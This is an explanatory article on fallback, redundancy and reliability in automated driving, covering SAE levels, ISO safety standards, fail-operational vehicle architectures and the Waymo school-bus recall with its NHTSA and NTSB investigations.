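# Automated Driving When the System or the Driver Fails: Reliability, Fallback and Assessment in Real Traffic

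## What can fail in automated driving, and who must respond

In automated driving, hardware and software steer and brake a road vehicle, monitor the traffic and react to it. Systems range from motorway features in private cars, which drive for part of a trip, to robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Every such system eventually meets something it cannot handle. A sensor fails, the software misreads a scene, fog sets in, or the person who should take over has fallen asleep. Engineers call the response to such an event fallback, and who must respond depends on how much of the driving the system had taken on.

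Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). J3016 defines terms but sets no requirements, so a feature can fit the definition of an automation level and still be dangerous.

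### One motorway trip at three levels

Suppose a commuter drives ten minutes from home to a motorway, stays on it for forty minutes, and leaves by an exit into town. SAE International defines the driving task as the moment-by-moment work done in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to others. The task excludes trip planning, which is choosing the destination and the route.

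The commuter's car has a feature for motorways. Its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, is motorway driving in fair weather with visible lane lines. Outside those conditions, such as on the streets near home and in town, the commuter drives. SAE levels therefore apply to the feature in use, not to the car, which might offer a Level 2 feature on one road and a Level 4 parking feature at the end of it. There are six levels, from 0 (no sustained automation) to 5 (no ODD limits). Level 1 automates either steering or speed. At Levels 2, 3 and 4, it becomes difficult to say who must respond when something goes wrong.

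If the motorway feature is Level 2, the car holds its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the commuter is still the driver. The feature recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the commuter has to watch for the rest and step in without waiting for a warning. The system is not required to give one for an event it cannot recognise. Even when a warning comes, it may leave no time to respond. In an SAE International example involving a simpler Level 1 steering feature, the camera fails and the feature shows a malfunction message and switches off at the same moment.

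At Level 3 the feature becomes an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The commuter may now look away from the road but becomes the fallback user, who must take over when the ADS issues a transition demand ("request to intervene" in J3016). If a radar fails, the ADS issues the demand and keeps driving for at least several seconds while slowing down. The fallback user must be receptive, which requires less attention than watching the road, just as a person can respond to a fire alarm without having listened for one. The user must also be receptive to failures that anybody would feel. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should take over even without a demand, but the user isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror.

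At Level 4 the commuter is a passenger and may sleep. The ADS performs both the driving and the fallback, which ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC), usually a stop somewhere out of the way. Near the end of the motorway, the ADS alerts the passenger to resume driving. If the passenger stays asleep, the ADS stops the car.

| Event on the motorway | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
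| A radar or camera fails | The driver takes over at once, perhaps without warning | The ADS issues a transition demand and drives on for several seconds; the fallback user takes over | The ADS performs the fallback, on backup parts if necessary |
| A tyre bursts | The driver responds | The fallback user feels it and responds, with or without a demand | The ADS responds |
| Lane lines vanish for a long stretch | The driver responds | The fallback user responds to a demand | The ADS responds, and may invite the passenger to drive |
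| The person is asleep | Misuse: the driver is still responsible for watching | Misuse: the demand goes unanswered and the car may stop in its lane | Allowed: the ADS needs no help |

Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when a clear hard shoulder is available. They remain Level 3 because this ability is not guaranteed everywhere in their ODD, and that guarantee is the main difference between Level 3 and Level 4.

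A vehicle's automation level identifies who is supposed to respond, but it is not evidence that they will. A Level 3 user who has dozed off is still, by definition, the fallback user. Manufacturers assign levels according to what they intended to build, and SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could confirm the assignment. A prototype meant for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and has to intervene, much as a Level 2 driver would.

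### Reliability, robustness, resilience and safety

People use these four words almost interchangeably about automated vehicles, and the differences matter for judging them.

NIST, the US standards institute, uses ISO's definition of reliability in its AI Risk Management Framework: the ability to work as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The framework, as reproduced in Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance when circumstances vary. For a car, those circumstances include rain, low sun, odd road markings and other drivers behaving badly.

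Resilience has no settled meaning. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (2020), a paper on robots in general, counts robustness, redundancy and resourcefulness as parts of it. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (2019) divides it into what designers build in beforehand and how a system "bounces back" at runtime after a failure. For driving, it is more useful to define resilience narrowly, as limiting the harm from a failure and recovering afterwards. The 2020 paper's broader definition rules out a car that is resilient but not robust, even though such a car is easy to imagine.

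Safety, for ISO, is the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. That makes safety a matter of degree and of judgement. (Manufacturers increasingly have to argue the judgement in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.)

Four imaginary vehicles show that a vehicle can have one of these properties without the others. The first is only reliable. Its components work flawlessly for ten years on the dry roads it was designed for, but its makers specified too short a following distance, so it always drives too close to the car ahead. It does worse on wet roads and has no way to handle a fault. The second car is robust enough to cope with spray, glare and faded lane markings, but it has none of the other properties. Its computer crashes every few hours, and with no backup, the steering fails in the middle of a bend.

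The third car is resilient. It loses its camera most weeks and drizzle confuses it, yet each time it reaches the hard shoulder, restarts and finishes the trip. Any one of those stops is well handled. A hard shoulder is still a dangerous place to sit, though, and a car that visits one several times a journey could easily run up more risk than anyone should accept. The fourth is safe and useless, a low-speed shuttle on a private campus that halts at every shadow and waits for a technician. It hurts nobody and takes nobody anywhere. (On a motorway the same habit would make it unsafe too.)

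Safety engineers have long distinguished reliability from safety. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) applies the distinction to autonomous systems, noting that reliable systems can be unsafe and safe ones unreliable. Nancy Leveson, whose book *Engineering a Safer World* is a standard text, went further and called high reliability "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by a reliability specialist, quotes that line and concedes that there is no direct link, but maintains that the two correlate. Both views can be right about cars. Fewer broken brakes mean fewer crashes, but much of what goes wrong in automated driving involves no broken part.

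### What makes a fallback necessary

The triggers fall into four groups: component faults, functional insufficiencies, departures from the ODD, and failures by people.

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers component faults. Its first part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), limits the scope to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions can be random hardware failures, such as a cracked joint on a circuit board, or systematic ones, such as a design error in every copy of the product. A burst tyre is neither electrical nor electronic, so it is at the edge of the standard's scope, although it can require a response just as a failed radar can.

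Engineers usually guard against component faults by fitting two of the same component and comparing their outputs. This doesn't work in a common-cause failure, where a single cause disables both. In an ISO example, a system compares the readings of two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system keeps using the wrong readings.

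Functional insufficiencies are hazards that arise even when every part works. ISO (2022) covers them in a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The system's perception is not accurate enough (a performance insufficiency), and something about that sign on that road exposes the weakness (a triggering condition). The insufficiency can also lie in the specification, as when designers never listed an uncommon road sign and the system cannot process it.

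ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. ISO 21448 covers cases where the function works as intended but is not safe enough. ISO acknowledges that such insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but assigns them their own countermeasures, including a search for the scenarios that expose them. Both standards partly cover foreseeable misuse and the vehicle's surroundings, while a third, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on the vehicle's security. The division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 may change. Model Engineering Solutions, a software vendor, reports that a working group on the next edition of ISO 26262, dated 2027, is exploring how to include parts of safe nominal performance.

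J3016 defines fallback as a response to a system failure or an exit from the ODD. ISO 21448 adds the detection of a functional insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behaviour. Functional insufficiencies are harder to detect than component failures. When a radar fails and stops sending data, other components can detect the loss. A classifier that mistakes a sign for a car may report a car with high confidence, which gives downstream components no indication of the error. Many functional insufficiencies will therefore never trigger a fallback, however good the fallback is.

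A vehicle can leave the ODD predictably, as at the end of the motorway, or abruptly, as in a fog bank. Deciding when it has left also takes some judgement. SAE International describes a Level 3 feature that needs visible lane lines and meets a short stretch without them. The feature keeps driving by using a digital map, its other sensors and the path of the vehicle in front. When the lines disappear again for longer, it issues a transition demand. ISO counts the system's own sensing and computing capabilities among the conditions of the ODD, so an iced-over camera could plausibly be classed as a fault, an insufficiency or an ODD exit. The commuter needs the same response in each case, but engineers would start looking for a remedy in different places.

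The user can fail too. Inattention and incapacity both leave a takeover request unanswered; a heart attack is not the user's fault, but it affects a takeover in the same way as sleep. ISO distinguishes two kinds of misuse. Direct misuse helps to cause the hazardous behaviour, as when a commuter switches on a motorway feature in town, where it does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse does not change the system's behaviour but removes the chance of correcting it. In the standard's Level 2 example, a car with a driver-monitoring camera follows a wrong path. Harm follows only if something triggers the wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and something else causes the camera to miss the inattention. These conditions are not independent, because a system that rarely errs breeds overconfidence, which ISO also names as a source of misuse.

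At Level 4, the passenger is no longer on this list, but other people still are. ISO 21448 also covers remote users and back offices whose involvement can affect the vehicle's decisions.

### From detecting the problem to recovering from it

A full response follows the same steps whatever the trigger. The vehicle or the person detects the problem, chooses a response, carries it out, reaches a stable state and later recovers. Any of these steps can go wrong. The commuter's car, driving at Level 4 and 110 km/h with a failing radar, serves as an example.

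Detection can miss a fault, as with the two agreeing sensors, or report one that doesn't exist, so that the car stops on a motorway for no reason. Designers can make one error rarer by accepting more of the other, but either can cause harm at motorway speed.

The ADS might then continue slowly with reduced capability ("limp home"), head for the hard shoulder, or stop where it is. The right choice depends on the vehicle and the place. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, gives two contrasting examples. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault might ease onto the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser scanner) might stop immediately. The ADS can choose badly even when its hardware is fine, because it relies on its own interpretation of the scene, which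 may be wrong.

The minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the step that carries out the choice. It needs brakes, steering, power and enough working sensors to find a gap in the next lane, many of which may just have failed. At Level 3 this step normally belongs to the fallback user, who may respond late, clumsily or not at all. If no one responds, or if a Level 4 system has lost even its backup power, the remaining option is for the vehicle to bring itself to a controlled stop in its path, which SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy. This is a function of the vehicle rather than of the ADS, and it does not count as fallback.

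The manoeuvre should end in the minimal risk condition (MRC), though not all definitions of the MRC require risk to be minimal. In January 2020, BSI described it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but from June of that year it required only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk. The wording in J3016 is close to BSI's later version and allows anything from a stop in the current lane to a return to the depot.

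Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, objects that this definition sets too low a standard for weak systems. If the MRC is whatever state a given ADS can reach in the circumstances, then an ADS that can only ever stop in its lane always reaches it, and so qualifies as Level 4. Smith would distinguish the attainable condition from the expected one, which is the best that a working ADS could achieve with this vehicle on this road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may only be able to stop in its lane, but the expected place is the shoulder, so the ADS has failed even if it could do no better. Smith admits that somebody would have to decide where the ADS ends and the rest of the car begins, and a brake actuator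 could go on either side. But his distinction makes clearer than the official definition does that a stop can be the best option left and still be a failure. There is also a dispute over whether a stopped vehicle is safe at all, which a crash in San Francisco in October 2023 made concrete.

Recovery usually involves people again. A repair crew may come out, or a remote driver may steer the vehicle back to its yard. Often the car only needs advice. In one example from SAE International, a driverless car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This requires a free assistant and a working data link. Without both, the car stays where it stopped, and if that is a live lane, it is a hazard to traffic behind it.

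## A redundant vehicle design: staying in control after a component fails

A Level 4 car has to complete a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) even when a part it needs for the manoeuvre has just failed. It therefore has redundancy, meaning a second copy of each essential part. The second copy is already running, and the two are arranged so that a single fault is unlikely to affect both.

### Why switching off is not a safe response

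Many systems in ordinary cars respond to their own faults by switching off. If the electric steering assistance fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Fritzsch and Hellhake, 2021) describes this response as the norm for partial automation, where the supervising driver is the backup. Without that driver, switching off is itself a hazard because the car keeps moving. At 110 km/h it covers about 31 metres every second, and on a bend it would leave its lane within a couple of seconds if nothing steered it.

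In the TU Wien thesis *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, Schorn (2021) examined what could go wrong with an automated car's main computer. Schorn gave an interrupted power supply and missing steering commands ASIL D, the strictest grade in ISO 26262. Schorn also gave this grade to missing drive and brake commands, because the car might be standing on a level crossing at the time.

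Engineers use three terms for how a system behaves after a fault, often without defining them. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) proposes defining them by whether the system still does its job and whether the risk stays reasonable. A fail-safe system stops doing its job and moves to a defined condition in which the risk is acceptable. A fail-degraded system keeps working safely at reduced performance, like a combustion engine in limp-home mode. A fail-operational system keeps working at full performance. Many engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for any system that keeps performing the needed function after a fault, at least for long enough to stop safely. This section uses the term in that looser sense.

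Stolte and colleagues illustrate the terms with two electric motors that turn the same steering rack. If motor A develops a fault and its protection cuts its torque to zero, motor A on its own is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving. Switching off is therefore a good response for a faulty component when another component still works. The label applies only to a particular combination of faults, because steering that survives the loss of motor A may not survive the loss of both motors.

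### One car, part by part

In 2022 the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz published a design with five units. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) later modelled it for a Level 4 motorway feature in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*. The primary system plans the path and drives the car in normal conditions. A monitoring system uses its own model of the surroundings to check whether each planned path is safe. A fallback system continuously calculates an MRM from the car's current position.

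The remaining two units are identical decision units, which receive both plans and the monitor's results. They pass the primary's commands to the steering and brakes unless the monitor has rejected them, in which case they pass on the fallback's. They also send the monitor a copy of what they received, so that it can detect when a faulty computer has sent it one plan and the decision units another. If neither plan is usable, or both decision units have failed, the car carries out a stored manoeuvre, such as a controlled deceleration to a stop.

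Drago and colleagues label the primary "SAE L2 System", presumably because it would need a driver to watch it if the monitor did not. Perception and planning software is too complex to verify completely, so designers have to assume that it can fail in any way, including by sending plausible but wrong commands. The decision units are deliberately kept simple enough to verify, and there is a second one in case the first stops working. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024), a preview of a conference talk, reports that an industry working group judged designs with this combination of "doer", "checker" and fallback the most suitable for highly automated driving.

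Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, describe a generic Level 4 layout that could supply the hardware for Kopetz's decision-making design. It has 18 elements: eight sensors, two computers, two network paths, two power paths, and four actuators for steering and braking. If the primary system runs on one computer and the fallback on the other, each with its own power, no single component failure should leave the car without control.

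The sensors overlap but have different strengths. In a scoring system that Ferreira and Fallahi invented for the purpose, cameras are best at identifying objects, lidar at measuring their distance and radar at measuring their speed. In this scoring, fog reduces the camera's contribution to 45% of its daytime value and radar's to 90%. Losing the radar is therefore a much bigger problem in fog than on a clear day.

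### From a dead computer to a standstill

Suppose the commuter's Level 4 car is travelling at 110 km/h when its main computer loses power. The rest of the car must first detect the loss. Computers in such systems usually send each other heartbeats, which are short messages containing a counter that goes up each time, and treat missing heartbeats as a failure.

Schorn measured how long the switch to a standby computer takes. Two automotive computers ran side by side on a bench, one active and one on standby, with heartbeats every 10 milliseconds (ms). The standby took over after two missed heartbeats. Schorn then disconnected the active computer's power supply, a simple case of fault injection (deliberately introducing a fault to observe the response). Output messages had been arriving about every 10 ms, and the gap at the switchover was 60.4 ms. This was within the range of 51.5 to 71.4 ms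 that Schorn had calculated, which depended on when the fault struck and how the two computers' schedules lined up. The messages contained random numbers instead of driving commands, and the published timings cover only one switchover, so the test provides evidence about speed but hardly any about reliability.

In 60 ms the commuter's car travels 1.8 metres. If the steering and brakes hold their last commands for that long, the passenger may not notice anything. The decision units then switch to the fallback's path, which is ready because the fallback has been calculating it all along. The second power path keeps enough of the steering and braking alive to follow it. If the hard shoulder is free and the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it comes to rest about 10 seconds and 160 metres after the failure. (Those last figures are illustrative.)

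Heartbeats reveal a failure only when a computer stops sending them. A computer can still send them on time while planning a path into a barrier, and then the monitor has to reject the path. If the monitor accepts an unsafe path, nothing downstream corrects the mistake, and Drago and colleagues classify the result as catastrophic. Some errors get past every onboard check, as happened with robotaxis around school buses.

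Engineers can study such failures in simulation without putting anyone at risk. In *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems by Supporting Operation Simulation*, Su, Kang and colleagues (2023) propose a method for injecting sensor noise, flipped bits and blocked camera views under different weather conditions. In their small case study, an object detector worked well in daytime and at dawn but was vulnerable when something solid covered part of the image. They describe these results only in words, without detection rates.

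### What a second channel is worth

An invented example shows how much protection two channels give. Let each channel, meaning a computer with everything it needs to control the car, fail at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. Either one can fail first, so first failures occur at twice that rate. The car then drives for some time T on the surviving channel, which has a chance of 0.0001 × T of failing too. If the failures are independent, the rate of losing both is

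2 × 0.0001² × T, with T in hours.

For comparison, the hardware part of ISO 26262 sets a target for hazards graded ASIL D. Random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once per 100 million hours.

| Illustrative case | Rate of losing both channels, per hour | Compared with the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures, car drives on for an hour | 2 in 100 million | Twice as high |
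| Independent failures, car stops within 10 seconds | About 5.6 in 100 billion | About 180 times lower |
| 5% of failures disable both channels at once | 5 in a million | 500 times higher |

Stopping within 10 seconds instead of driving on for an hour makes an independent double failure 360 times rarer. That is a strong argument for stopping soon, although it doesn't address whether the place is a good one to stop. Stopping sooner doesn't reduce common-cause failures, because both channels fail together and the vehicle never drives on just one. To reach the target in the last row, each channel would have to fail 500 times less often, or the shared portion of failures would have to fall from 5% to 0.01%. A third copy of the same computer wouldn't help if the same cause disabled all three.

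The 5% is not especially pessimistic. Drago and colleagues tried values from 5% to 20%, based on preliminary estimates and on guidelines agreed with an industry working group. Fraunhofer's preview names sufficient independence between subsystems as a key challenge for the same group. Separate wiring and power supplies help, as do different chips and different software. Schorn's design assumed that the computers' system software had no faults, and Schorn concedes that this would not hold in practice and suggests using different operating systems. (A common cause can also disable many vehicles at once, as one did in Wuhan in March 2026.)

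The comparison with ISO 26262 is rough. The target covers random hardware failures, whereas many common causes are software design errors, for which the standard sets development rules instead of a permitted failure rate. Losing both channels also does not necessarily lead to a crash, because the stored manoeuvre may still stop the car.

### Four designs compared

Drago and colleagues used failure rates of this kind to model four complete designs mathematically. The model assumes that each complex unit fails on average once in 100,000 hours and each simple unit once in a million. In the baseline case, common causes account for 12.5% of the complex units' failure rate, 30% of failures produce wrong output instead of no output, and the stored manoeuvre works 85% of the time. The model follows each design for up to 35,000 hours, or about four years of non-stop driving, with no repairs.

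One design has three full channels and takes a majority vote. The channels run different software to make common-cause failures rarer, but different software can produce different plans even when nothing is wrong. When such disagreements occurred once in 10,000 hours, this design was the worst for both safety and continuity of service. When they were ten or a hundred times rarer, it kept driving longer than any other design, but it also spent more of its time driving with failed channels, and its safety declined faster.

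Kopetz's design begins a stop after any single failure in its primary, monitor or fallback. Its trips ended sooner, but its safety was steadier and ranked second over the modelled period. The design that ranked first has one monitor for the primary and another for the fallback. However, it can keep driving after losing its fallback, and if the model runs until every car has stopped or crashed, it ends in an unsafe state more often than Kopetz's does. Which design looks safer depends partly on how long the car goes without a repair, and assuming no repairs puts any fault-tolerant design at a disadvantage.

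A longer average time before the car stops operating does not necessarily mean that a design is safer. In the fourth design, AD-EYE, raising the proportion of failures that produce wrong output from 10% to 50% increased this time. This is partly because no unit in AD-EYE checks the fallback's output. If the fallback starts producing wrong output, the fault can go unnoticed and the car can keep driving without a usable backup.

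The stored manoeuvre's success rate mattered most for AD-EYE and Kopetz's design, which rely on it most. Drago and colleagues varied it from 75% to 95%, and nobody has checked the range against real vehicles. Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto, which started the industry group behind the guidelines. The paper presents the comparison between designs as more reliable than the numbers themselves, which seems right.

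### Several faults in a row: a concept from 2020

Car designers commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, set out to handle two faults in succession, and some cases of three. They considered three channels and a vote, as in the Boeing 777's flight controls, too expensive for cars. Instead they added two cheaper channels to the normal one: a safety channel with simpler software and its own sensors and network, and an emergency channel that uses no sensors and simply brakes. (*Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) came out in favour of more hardware, with four processors of which two must work, an arrangement established mainly in military equipment, spaceflight and nuclear power.)

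The car's response depends on which components still work. If the safety channel fails, the car makes a "Detour" to the nearest repair shop using its normal channel. If the normal channel fails, the safety channel pulls the car over gently in a "Comfort Stop". A further fault in the main network or the main controller leads to a "Safe Stop", in which the safety channel powers off the main controller and pulls over quickly, or stops in the lane if necessary. If the safety channel fails during a Comfort Stop, or the normal channel fails during a Detour, the car brakes blindly in an "Emergency Stop". A Detour resembles the hour on one channel in the earlier example, and the stops resemble the 10 seconds.

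Fu and colleagues trace a case with three faults. A sensor fails, and the software that monitors it fails before reporting the problem. A layer above detects the software failure and shuts down the affected part of the system, and the safety channel begins a Comfort Stop. The safety controller then also fails, and the layer that detected the software failure commands the brakes to engage.

They also wrote the concept as a set of state machines and used a program to check every state the system could reach. The final version had more than a billion. An early version passed the check when the network could hold one or two waiting messages. When it could hold three, the program found a deadlock after more than ten days of computing. Reports about a broken safety sensor had filled the network, so the command to start the Detour could not get through. A road test would have been very unlikely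 to produce that sequence.

The proof holds only under the generous assumptions that every fault is detected, that the power supply and the second network never fail, and that faults occur only in combinations that leave some response available. Fu and colleagues also treat the car as safe as soon as a Safe Stop or an Emergency Stop begins, although a car braking blindly from motorway speed is not yet safe.

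### Matching redundancy to the ODD

Ferreira and Fallahi determine how much of this hardware a particular car needs from its ODD and from what it must do after each fault. Their method lists the capabilities required in each condition, such as rain or fog. For each listed fault, it specifies whether the car must continue with reduced performance or only complete an MRM. It then checks whether the surviving hardware is good enough, both overall and in each direction around the car. The method rejects designs that fail this check, regardless of cost, and compares the costs of the rest.

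Ferreira and Fallahi tried this on their 18-element layout in six urban conditions, using invented values throughout. The full layout failed the test in six cases. The worst case was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. Adding hardware was one possible remedy, but the layout passed without it once the required response to camera, lidar and radar failures was an MRM instead of continued driving.

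The rear camera was the only component that could be removed outright, and no two components could be removed together. Merging sensors offered more options. The best one removed the rear lidar, transferred half of its function to the front lidar, and cut lifetime cost by 5.55%. The saving stayed positive under all 5,000 sets of cost assumptions, though it fell as low as 0.75%. However, with this design the vehicle had to stop after four of the five types of sensor fault, and the cost model leaves out towing, interrupted trips and idle vehicles, which may offset some of the saving. More stops also mean more cars standing where other traffic does not expect them.

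A method like this can only protect against the faults on its list. Stolte and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that overlooking a single combination of faults is enough to invalidate a claim that a whole system is fail-operational, and that knowing every combination is "challenging to say the least". A cost review removes spare capacity that has no assigned purpose, such as a rear lidar that seems unnecessary for the listed faults, but that lidar may be the only sensor still working after a fault that nobody thought of.

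Ferreira and Fallahi do not treat redundancy as waste. They say that a real project would need its own fault analysis and would have to model common causes separately. That would lengthen the list of faults, but the list would still have gaps. A better defence of their approach is that spare parts give little protection against unforeseen faults when they resemble the parts they back up, as the 5% example shows. Schorn's method suggests a compromise in which designers state which faults the system covers and add a "never-give-up" strategy for the rest. A car could then lose its rear lidar and keep an independent means of stopping. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because Ferreira and Fallahi tested their slimmer designs only against the faults they had listed.

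## Robotaxis and school buses: errors the system does not notice

Backup hardware helps only once the car has detected a fault. In the autumn of 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove past stopped school buses although the cars' sensors and computers were working normally. In the incidents that led to a recall, the car slowed or stopped for the bus and then set off again too early.

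American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the driver's side. While a bus uses them to load or unload children, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. On an undivided road, oncoming drivers must stop too.

### From Atlanta to a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street on 22 September, facing the right-hand side of a stopped school bus, and halted. It then steered right briefly to clear the corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove down the road past its left side. On the way it passed close to children who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm.

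NHTSA had only this one report, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses had been recording them. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, cites 19 incidents that the school district had documented by late November. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more incidents.

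The Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo disagreed. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. No car had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owned all of them and had already replaced the software.

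### An old rule and a new prediction

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report a recall. The software had long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo issued a release that also changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September.

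With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then applied the rule against blocking such vehicles, and the car moved off while the stop arm was still out. The rule had not caused this behaviour before the August release. The hazard came from combining a sensible rule with a changed prediction method, so separate tests of each could have missed it.

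Under ISO 21448, this is a functional insufficiency. The software ranked two rules wrongly, and the mistake showed when the car met a stopped bus that the software predicted would move. No part had failed, so there were no missing heartbeat signals to detect. School buses are also common on city streets, and a robotaxi has to handle them. Neither event that calls for a fallback under J3016, a system failure or an exit from the ODD, had occurred, so the software had no sign that anything was wrong.

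People, rather than the driving system, found the error. On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring picked up an event in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on, but Waymo only later recognised it as the first of the series. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such violations and identified the cause. A safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule on 30 October, and Waymo updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the behaviour in that time.

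The new software prioritizes staying still for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way, which prevents one kind of violation but not others. TechCrunch's *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior* reports Waymo's explanation that the Atlanta car could not see the stop sign or the lights. This is plausible for a car on the right of the bus, since the stop arm is on the left. Ranking the rules better does not help when the car has no evidence that the school-bus rule applies. A careful human driver might have seen the children getting off and concluded that it did.

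### The violations that came after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said at the time that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district told NHTSA that five more incidents had followed in November, and its lawyers wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Those five incidents are weak evidence against the fix because the district counted from the date of a letter that Waymo sent on 5 November, the day the rollout began, and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

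The 2026 violations are harder to explain that way. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that an incident on 25 March became part of a second federal investigation.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall had fixed the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, in which NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says most occurred after 17 November 2025. The agency is keeping the total confidential. It will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

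The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them came after it, because the faulty release was on the road for about two months and the period after the fix lasted almost a year. To use invented numbers, if the fleet committed 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, 60% of the violations would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 61%. If the fleet also grew, the rate per car would have fallen further.

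Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would show whether the remedy worked. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had encountered one. Until such figures are public, the filing supports the conclusion that violations continued after the remedy, but not that the remedy had no effect. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and an authority that decides to issue it, so violations could still occur during months without citations.

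Waymo defended itself partly by citing its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, objected that this excused a danger to children that had recurred dozens of times despite at least two failed attempts to fix it. A Waymo product manager told ABC News that people should not expect perfection, but he also accepted that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars had to follow the rules, Good Morning America reports. Koopman's argument is stronger on one point, because a good overall record is poor evidence about a particular rare behaviour. A car can pass many buses illegally before a child steps out at the wrong moment.

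### A wrong answer from Michigan

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs one of the Austin incidents from video. Its preliminary findings show that remote staff can contribute to such errors.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the driver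 behind it.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and people were driving five of them. That partly supports Waymo's point about human drivers, but it doesn't excuse the error of the robotaxi, which had responded correctly at first and then passed the bus.

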